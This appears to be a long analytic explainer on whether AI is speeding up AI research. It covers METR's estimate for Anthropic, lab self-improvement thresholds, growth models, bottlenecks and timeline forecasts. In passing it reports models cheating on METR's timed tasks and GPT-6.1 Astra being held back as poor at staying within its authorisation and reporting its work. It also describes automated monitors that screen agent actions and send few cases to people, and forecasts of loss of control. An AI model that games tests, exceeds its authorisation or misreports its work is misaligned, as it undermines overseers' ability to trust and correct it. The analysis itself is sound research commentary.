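Anthropic also used its own models to assign the ratings. If these models overrate Claude, 26% is too high. The rise since February would still be informative if they overrated Claude equally in both months, but Anthropic should probably have people check the ratings.

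People at Anthropic still oversee the company's AI agents, but they depend on other software to select cases for them to review. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions during the month. An automated monitor checked actions before the agents carried them out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. A second automated system reviewed the records afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, or roughly one for every 4.5 million decisions.

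OpenAI's claim in September that it had built an "automated AI research intern" describes a similar division of work. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that works under human direction and can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed a person to intervene. Since this counts only the successes, agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks without help, so a researcher who leaves an agent alone with a day's work should expect the result to be unfinished or wrong more often than not.

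### The companies' own thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic have each defined a level of self-improvement that calls for stronger precautions. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer assisting each of them would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be an agent better than any human research scientist. Another would be models improving by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

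By that definition, GPT-6.2 Astra's High rating reflects how useful the model is to researchers and doesn't imply that it can run a research programme. The Critical level is far beyond anything METR found at Anthropic. In the Amdahl illustration, a fivefold speed-up would require AI to make about 87% of the work 12 times faster.

Anthropic's threshold is much closer. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than more compute or other inputs. Rodriguez explains that Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps by then to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its own AI development.

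In August, Anthropic said in a risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

METR checked this claim in a second publication, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's "early warning threshold" and that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

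Anthropic has since moved towards METR's view. In the filing for its stock market listing, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted material, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

The second condition is easier to satisfy because it requires only that AI be a *plausible* cause. METR's guess of 80% clearly meets it, and AI would still be a plausible cause even if nostalgebraist's objection were right. The first condition is harder to judge because METR's main estimate of 1.9 is just below 2, its error margins extend well to either side, and Anthropic only has to *expect* a doubling.

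The baseline is also debatable. METR compared the current rate with an average over March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The ratio would be lower if Anthropic had improved faster earlier, and higher if AI was already contributing a good deal in 2025, because METR's baseline would then be too fast. The policy is also about overall capabilities, while the best evidence covers only well-specified tasks.

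So Anthropic could deny that it has crossed the threshold without contradicting anything METR published. But the threshold exists to give early warning, so Anthropic should probably not wait for a confidence interval that excludes 1.9. The company also decides for itself when it has crossed, and it has mixed incentives. Investors may like to hear that Claude is speeding up its own development, but crossing the threshold means Anthropic has to have the extra security and monitoring in place.

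McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised a report from Anthropic on the pace of its progress and where the company stands relative to its policy. That report could resolve the question about the baseline, because Anthropic has the early scores. The report would be more convincing if METR could publish whatever early scores it had seen.

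## Would AI that improves AI keep speeding up?

Anthropic's progress has probably sped up with people involved throughout, so acceleration doesn't require removing them. Even if AI took over every step of the research, it could still improve more slowly each year because it had already found the easy improvements.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* separates two of the assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. The loop has to close, so that models can keep producing models, and it has to amplify itself, so that each new model brings bigger improvements than the last. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply to Good that an explosion may not follow, because improvements may get harder to find or part of the loop may hit a bottleneck. They ask instead whether acceleration could be self-sustaining, with progress getting faster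 even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay the same.

### A model of research that feeds on itself

Economists usually start from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. For AI, it looks like this:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

$A$ is the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. The training time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so by that measure $A$ rose 700-fold. The left-hand side is the speed at which $A$ grows. $R$ is research effort, including people, AI agents and experiments, and $c$ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

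The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. If $\lambda = 1$, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. $\lambda$ is below 1 if researchers duplicate work or wait for one another's results. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If $\beta$ is above zero, a fixed research team produces smaller and smaller percentage gains.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software gets more research out of the same chips, so the simplest assumption is that $R$ grows in proportion to $A$. The growth rate is then

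$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

and each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. Take $\lambda = 1$, and say the first doubling takes a year. If $\beta = 0.8$, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and the tenth takes three and a half months. If $\beta = 1.25$, each takes about 19% longer, and the tenth takes nearly five years. Nobody is doing any of the research in either case.

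The result is just as sensitive to $\lambda$. If a laboratory runs thousands of agents that mostly try the same things, $\lambda$ might be 0.5, and each doubling would take 23% longer than the last even with $\beta$ at 0.8. Phil Trammell, one of Cunningham's co-authors, argues in a July report for Epoch AI that limits on parallel work could delay a technological singularity even after AI has automated research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites his report.

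A singularity, in the mathematical sense, means that $A$ becomes infinite at a definite date. This happens in the accelerating case, where the doubling times add up to less than eight years however many doublings there are. No real system does this. The 51st doubling would take under nine hours, far less than a large training run takes today. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth can reach a singularity only if the time to go round the loop rapidly approaches zero. The paper also describes a class of growth, neglected in its view by other work, that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, so progress could be very fast even without a singularity.

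### How hard improvements are getting to find

In this model, progress accelerates if $\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1. Researchers can estimate the ratio from history without knowing either exponent. If $A$ has been growing at a steady rate, then $R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$ must have stayed constant, which gives

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{\text{growth rate of } A}{\text{growth rate of } R}$$

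Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort each tripled every year, which makes the ratio exactly 1. But the paper also collects other estimates of how fast software has improved, and the answer depends heavily on which one is right. The last column below uses the same assumed yearly tripling of research effort for every estimate.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied $\lambda/\beta$ |
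|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 |
| Pretraining (the figure used in the calculation) | 3 times | 1.00 |
| All stages of training | 3.5 times | 1.14 |
| All stages of training, a later estimate | 10 times | 2.10 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the lowest of these would make each doubling take more than three times as long as the last, while the highest would make it take about 30% less time. The historical record therefore provides very little evidence about whether AI that improves AI would keep speeding up.

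The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, but OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If this means that total research effort is growing much faster than before, and software isn't improving faster to match, the ratio is lower than the older figures suggest.

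Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the model, this means $\beta$ is above zero, which makes an explosion less likely. An explosion is still possible, because progress can accelerate as long as $\beta$ is smaller than $\lambda$.

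### Is the loop strong enough today?

The cases above assume that software twice as good does twice as much research. Cunningham and colleagues split this into two steps that one can at least try to measure. Better software makes models more capable, and more capable models contribute more to research. The strength of the whole loop is

$$x = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times 6.5 \times u$$

and acceleration sustains itself if $x$ is greater than 1.

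The 6.5 is about how many points a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises when training compute grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). Doubling compute adds about 4.5 points. The calculation assumes that better software has the same effect on scores as more compute. The term $u$ is the proportional increase in research effort that comes from one extra point. If $\lambda/\beta$ is 1, $u$ has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15%, for progress to keep speeding up. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

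Opus 4.8 also scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had shown conclusively that AI sped up engineers at all. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Taking them at their word gives

$$u = \frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087, \qquad x \approx 0.56$$

This is the basis for the paper's finding that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a lower figure would make the loop weaker still. On the other hand, the figure is an average over 16 points, and the latest points have probably added more than the first ones. The two numbers are also for different models. The engineers gave the fourfold figure in a survey for Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8.

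In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They discuss several reasons an acceleration might not last, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The calculation also leaves out the revenue from more capable models, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next models more capable. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annualised rate of 8 times when he wrote. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to work more slowly than the software loop because it requires building data centres. But the two loops' strengths add together, so they could jointly pass the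 threshold even if neither does alone.

### Naam's estimate

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest post from September, he writes that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that AI can still automate only short stretches of the research process, that each gain in capability produces a smaller speed-up than the last, and that faster progress requires exponentially more chips and money. He also saw no sign yet that progress had accelerated.

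Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would have to be only 1.8 times stronger. How much one trusts the engineers could account for much of a gap this size. The table applies the same formula to smaller increases in research effort over the same 16 points.

| Increase in research effort | Loop strength $x$ | How much stronger it must become |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
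| 2 times | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 1.6 times | 0.19 | 5.2 times |
| 1.3 times | 0.11 | 9.4 times |

So Naam's range would follow if AI had increased research effort by only 30% to 60%. That figure could be right. Kwa's lowest estimate from Anthropic's merged code is that AI about doubled researchers' own output, but research effort also includes experiments, so the total would have increased by less.

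One reply to Naam is that his last argument is out of date, since METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic two months later. Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, argues in another reply that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that AI suddenly became good at, where a lot of progress comes from going through easy ideas with superhuman persistence.

Persistence helps less once the easy ideas run out. METR tested this by having AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT, and comparing the cost with that of human work. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Cunningham and a colleague compare this to picking apples, where the agent quickly takes everything within reach. The agents' results come from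 a single run, and a better model might find harder improvements.

AI that improves AI can also make fast progress for a while and then stall, because it helps with only part of the work. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half the compute. If agents eliminated the compute needed for one, overall efficiency would double and then stop improving. Some parts also have their own limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues think such "growth spurts" are likely because they expect agents to help most where results are easy to check.

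### What METR's measurement changes

METR estimates that Anthropic's models improve 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic's compute also kept growing that year, so the estimate doesn't directly measure whether AI that improves AI would keep speeding up on its own. A self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue even if compute stopped growing.

One can still ask how strong a loop would produce a speed-up of that size. Suppose that growing inputs alone would produce one unit of progress a year. Through the loop, that progress produces another $x$ units, which produce $x^2$ more, and so on:

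$$1 + x + x^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-x} \quad \text{if } x < 1$$

A speed-up of 1.9 implies that $x$ is about 0.47. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 implies values from 0.23 to 0.67. If AI accounts for only 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, the central figure falls to 0.42. These values are all below 1 and not far from the 0.56 from the engineers' survey. A laboratory can therefore double its pace with a loop about half as strong as it would need for self-sustaining acceleration. The laboratory would then stay at the faster pace as long as its inputs kept growing, and slow down if they stopped.

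This is only an illustration, and its weakest point is timing. The formula gives the pace at which progress eventually settles, but Anthropic's progress has had only about a year to do so. A loop with $x$ above 1 might also have produced a doubling by now and go on to produce a much larger speed-up. Repeating the measurement would help, because the ratio should level off if $x$ is below 1 and keep rising if it is above 1. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up since then look larger than it is.

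The new staff polls are less useful for estimating $u$, because they are consistent with a loop above its threshold or far below it. Reported uplift doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the best internal model. Taken literally, that would put $u$ above 15%, and the loop above its threshold, if the internal model scored less than 4.5 points higher. But in the earlier illustration of Amdahl's law, the same doubling made the whole company only about 8% faster, which is less than 2% a point when spread over 4.5 points. Infobae also reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort.

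### Chips, energy and data

Even a strong loop can weaken if something it needs becomes scarce. This is the better version of Bentley's objection about hardware.

Chips are the most obvious example. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3 times a year, and the compute used to train notable models has grown four to five times a year since 2010. If a company spent $10 billion on computing this year and tripled its spending every year to sustain similar growth, it would spend $2.4 trillion five years from now. Cheaper chips would help, but at some point the rest of the economy would also have to grow to pay for them. Basil Halperin, another coauthor of the paper, calls this "running out of GDP".

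Data centres also need electricity and land. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth of projects were cancelled because of it over three years. A software loop could continue on existing chips, but the economic loop needs new buildings, so planning disputes could slow it considerably.

Data may be another limit. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Cunningham and colleagues think that a laboratory can gain only once from filtering its pretraining text, but that AI could probably help produce more post-training data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Some data are not digital, and Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* points out that it may be some time before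 an AI can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers can't check the reasoning. Even if no bottleneck appears within the 12 months, one could still appear after several more doublings.

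### Can better ideas replace experiments?

In 2024, about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that never became part of a public product. If AI multiplied the number of researchers but not the number of chips, the researchers would share the same chips for their experiments. People disagree about how much this would slow them down.

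Optimists argue that better researchers need fewer experiments because they choose more informative ones, stop hopeless runs early, and learn from small models what others learn from large ones. Pessimists argue that nobody can predict which ideas will work at full size, so giving a laboratory a million brilliant researchers would mostly lengthen the wait for processors to test their ideas.

The elasticity of substitution, which Demirer and colleagues used for software, expresses this disagreement as a number. In the table, thinking and experiments have equal weight, and thinking increases 100-fold while experiments stay the same.

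| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited amount of thinking would only double output. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also worked on the paper, tried to estimate the actual elasticity from how laboratories responded to changes in the relative cost of researchers and compute, but their results were inconclusive.

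Some evidence from past improvements supports the pessimists. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones, so some of the best ideas may help only with a great deal of compute. In the extreme case, better software would stop helping until a laboratory had more chips. But laboratories have had more chips every year, which gave them good reason to look for ideas that work at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers with a fixed supply of chips would look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as university groups already do.

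A laboratory could test this by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of compute and research labour, and it could save money by using agents for some of the labour. Cunningham and colleagues also propose a much cheaper survey, which would ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If most of them expected little from extra researchers alone, that would be a good reason to think a shortage of chips would soon limit automated researchers.

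## When experts expect AI research without human involvement

Forecasts of when AI research will happen without people range from next year to the middle of the century. Some of that range comes from different views about feedback and chips, but much of it comes from forecasters predicting different events.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two milestones. The first is an "automated coder", which *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The second is a "superhuman AI researcher", which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.

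Both definitions depend on whether a company would give up its people or its AI if it had to choose. A company might prefer AI alone to people alone and still do better with both, just as people and computers together for a time played better chess than computers alone. So either milestone could arrive while people were still doing useful research.

Clark's forecast is closer to the question because it concerns a system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. The Decoder reports that he gave this about a 30% chance by the end of 2027, and Clark puts it at 60% or more by the end of 2028. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2027, these numbers imply a chance of about 43% that it happens in 2028 (30 of the remaining 70 percentage points). He thinks a proof of concept on a model well behind the frontier could come first, because the best models cost far more and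 take a lot of people's hard work.

OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a target, so it has no probability attached. In November the company said it was "making strong progress" towards a model that can advance deep learning and alignment by then, according to The Indian Express. That wording doesn't specify how much help the model may have. A September 2026 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki and others makes a narrower, tentative claim. Some of its extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

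The slowest well-known forecast is for general AI. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) said 2047. Both dates assume that this happens before 2100. The experts gave that a median chance of 80%, so the date by which they would consider it as likely as not is later than 2050.

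In the table, the blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, supplies a second opinion on the AI Futures Project's main forecast.

| Event | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Even odds by mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), since overtaken by the next row | April 2026 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues); somewhat under 50% in 2027 (thezvi) | November 2026 |
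| A system that could build its successor alone | About 30% by the end of 2027, at least 60% by the end of 2028 (Clark) | May 2026 |
| Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 (OpenAI) | Restated November 2026 |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 |
| AI better than most professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050 or 2047, if before 2100 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Spring 2026 |

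Definitions explain some of these differences, since an AI could run a laboratory's research and still be mediocre at legal work. But the last two rows describe similar achievements, and their forecasts are about two decades apart, so the forecasters do disagree. The institute surveyed its panel before METR's report on Anthropic came out, and it has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

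Participants in CSET's July 2025 workshop also disagreed about whether AI good enough to automate AI research would succeed at most other work. Some thought it self-evident that it would. Others expected it to need large amounts of data from each new field, or slow trial and error in the real world. People in the second group could accept both Clark's date and the panel's.

Dates for losing control of AI are even harder to compare. Lifland worries that humanity might no longer be in control within 3 to 12 months. thezvi quotes roon, an OpenAI employee, complaining that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others gradual disempowerment.

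### Turning time horizons into dates

Until this autumn, many forecasts relied on METR's time horizons. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes the geometric mean of the successful people's times as the length of each task. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person $t$ hours, and $\beta$ measures how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the chance is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

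To get a date, one picks a task length that seems important and counts the doublings needed to reach it. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in March 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, which is

$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{167}{16}\right) \approx 3.4$$

doublings away. At four months per doubling, a model reaches it in spring 2027. At seven months, the average over 2019 to 2025, it takes until early 2028. Clark cites Cotra's view that tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026 wouldn't be unreasonable, which is slightly faster than the four-month trend.

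The result depends on how the models are tested as well as on the models. When METR (2026) revised its tasks and testing software in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its estimates for versions of GPT-4 fell by as much as 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Although the models hadn't changed, the revision moves the date when models reach a working month in this extrapolation from about September 2027 to about June 2027.

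It is also unclear which task length to use as the threshold. A model with a 50% horizon of a month fails half of its month-long tasks, so Kokotajlo uses the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. In April he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change shortens the time needed to reach the threshold by about six months, because a factor of three is about 1.6 doublings and he assumes a doubling time of four months.

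By August the group had lost some confidence in the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they don't know what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also say that people strongly disagree about how much the doublings will speed up, which can lead to vastly different forecasts.

The measurements have since become the bigger problem. METR's tasks only extend to about 16 hours, so the starting point is a lower bound, and if the true figure was 32 hours, every date comes one doubling time earlier. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. That range covers about 4.6 doublings, more than the whole extrapolation. The high estimate puts GPT-5.6 Sol already past the working month, while the low one puts it behind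 Mythos Preview. We can't currently use time horizons to determine whether the date is 2027 or 2028.

The AI Futures Project's preferred replacement is uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the productivity of a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the group extrapolates the excess over 1. If uplift is 2 today, the excess is 1, and three doublings would raise the excess to 8 and uplift to 9. This measure avoids the question of task length but relies on productivity estimates, which people are bad at making.

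### How earlier forecasts fared

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, Kokotajlo says the group's forecasts were already later than 2027 when it published the scenario.

| Date | The group's forecast |
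|---|---|
| April 2025 | *AI 2027*: superintelligence by the end of 2027, as a scenario |
| December 2025 | Kokotajlo says "around 2030"; the group's model gives 2034 for superintelligence |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Dates get slightly earlier; Kokotajlo gives even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All of the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down |

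Across these rows, which are for different milestones, the dates moved later once and then earlier three times. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from roughly 2030 to 2027, and METR's report was the biggest reason.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities the scenario had forecast for 2025 were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. By November, the group was saying that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be true, because the November comparison covers only how much AI speeds up AI research, while the February one covers a range of measures. Being ahead in November therefore doesn't mean that AI progress as a whole was ahead of the scenario.

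Forecasters also underestimated the speed-up in 2026, at least if METR's central estimate is right. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. Lifland and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, which was the most aggressive.

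But METR's range goes down to 1.3. If AI accounted for 80% of that increase, its contribution would be

$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.3 = 1.24$$

which is inside Greenblatt's range. So the forecasters may have made a bad mistake or hardly any mistake, depending on where in METR's range the truth lies.

A forecast of what models can do without writing out their reasoning was more clearly off. *Think Fast* used data up to April 2026 to forecast a time horizon of 30 minutes for tasks done this way by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, so a model may have reached 30 minutes about three years early. That estimate is also rough, because Astra gets nearly everything in the test right.

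Some forecasts of rapid progress can't be checked yet. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and readers will be able to check that within months. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made this prediction testable and argued that it was unlikely to come true.

### What the November forecasts rest on

Lifland and colleagues reached their new date in several ways, which look like a lot of agreement.

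| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much work AI leads | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which assumes that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
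| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The methods aren't independent, though. Most of them start from data about Anthropic, and several use METR's estimate or the informal staff polls. If Anthropic's figures are misleading, most of the estimates in the table will be too. Todd's forecast, which thezvi quotes, has the same limitation because it extrapolates from Anthropic's automation figures. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, though people would still oversee that work, and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

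The forecast in the last row is the boldest and probably the least reliable. The group's model simulates many possible futures. Under Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4 in 100 contained a speed-up as large as 1.7, so the February date comes from the few extreme runs left after filtering. A result this surprising could mean that the world is like those runs, or that something is wrong with the model. Lifland and colleagues spend part of their update looking for such an error but reach no strong conclusion.

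In the typical surviving run, AI's research judgement already matched that of a median researcher in September 2026, but the agents in the shadow evaluations fell well short of that. The February date therefore depends on Anthropic's unreleased models being much better than the one in those tests, which they may be. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, which implies slower growth since then, the model gave a later date.

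thezvi thinks the change of view is in the right direction but that some people are now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a real possibility. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. He also asks why anyone needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months. One answer is that both companies have something to sell.

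### Why the same evidence leaves experts apart

CSET's workshop brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. The two groups often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation works.

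Three of these scenarios have already come up: a loop that keeps amplifying itself, a loop that fizzles out, and Amdahl's law. In the fourth, which CSET calls the "expanding pie", AI takes over one task after another, but further progress keeps requiring new kinds of contributions that only people can make. Research could go very fast, and people would still be central to it. The growing burden of code review at Anthropic is a small example.

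Each group can also explain away evidence against its view. At the time of the workshop, models were bad at using a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the screen. Someone expecting an explosion could point to the growing share of research tasks that AI can do. A sceptic could reply that these tasks are easy to describe and check, so fast progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner. CSET concluded that new data might not settle the dispute.

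METR's report has been a good test of that conclusion. Lifland changed his forecast by years because of the report, but he already used a model in which acceleration compounds. Someone who holds the expanding-pie view could accept every number in the report without giving up that view, because METR also found that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people.

CSET suggests watching how quickly AI moves from engineering to running experiments, then to coming up with ideas, and finally to strategy. CSET knew of no benchmarks for the last two, and warned that evidence about them may not appear until shortly before full automation. A sceptic's predictions could therefore hold on every test for years and then fail within a few months. CSET also suggests watching whether researchers whose tasks AI has taken over keep finding new ones that it can't do, which seems more useful for telling the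 pictures apart. If they stop, the expanding pie picture is wrong.

### Whether anyone will allow it

Most of these forecasts are about what AI could do. Lifland and colleagues state that theirs assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. But they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they don't think companies are on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. According to thezvi, Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security have improved a lot.

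The AI Futures Project wants a pause, which gives it a reason to publish alarming dates. But in December, when progress looked slower, it moved its dates later, which is evidence against such a bias.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed. Anthropic's commitments include letting outside evaluators work inside the company, which can make a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't slow development. McCandlish says in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that METR's investigation was separate from this arrangement.

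OpenAI temporarily paused training of its most capable systems and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what work it had done. By 17 November, Bloomberg (2026) reported that training had resumed and that OpenAI was releasing GPT-6.2 Astra.

Pauses like this have little effect on the forecasts. If one company stops for six weeks, its date moves by about six weeks, and the date when the first company builds a superhuman AI researcher may not move at all. A sustained slowdown across the industry would have a larger effect. If a superhuman AI researcher is ten months away at the current pace, as in the September 2027 estimate, halving everyone's pace now would put it twenty months away, in July 2028. That ten-month delay is larger than most of the differences between the methods in the table.

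OpenAI cut off the models' internet access before it resumed training, and that condition may matter more for human involvement than the pause did. The agents in *PostTrainBench* found their own training data online. An agent that can't do this needs a person, or a system that people control, to supply the data it requests. A company could therefore own a system that is able to build its successor but not allow it to do so alone.
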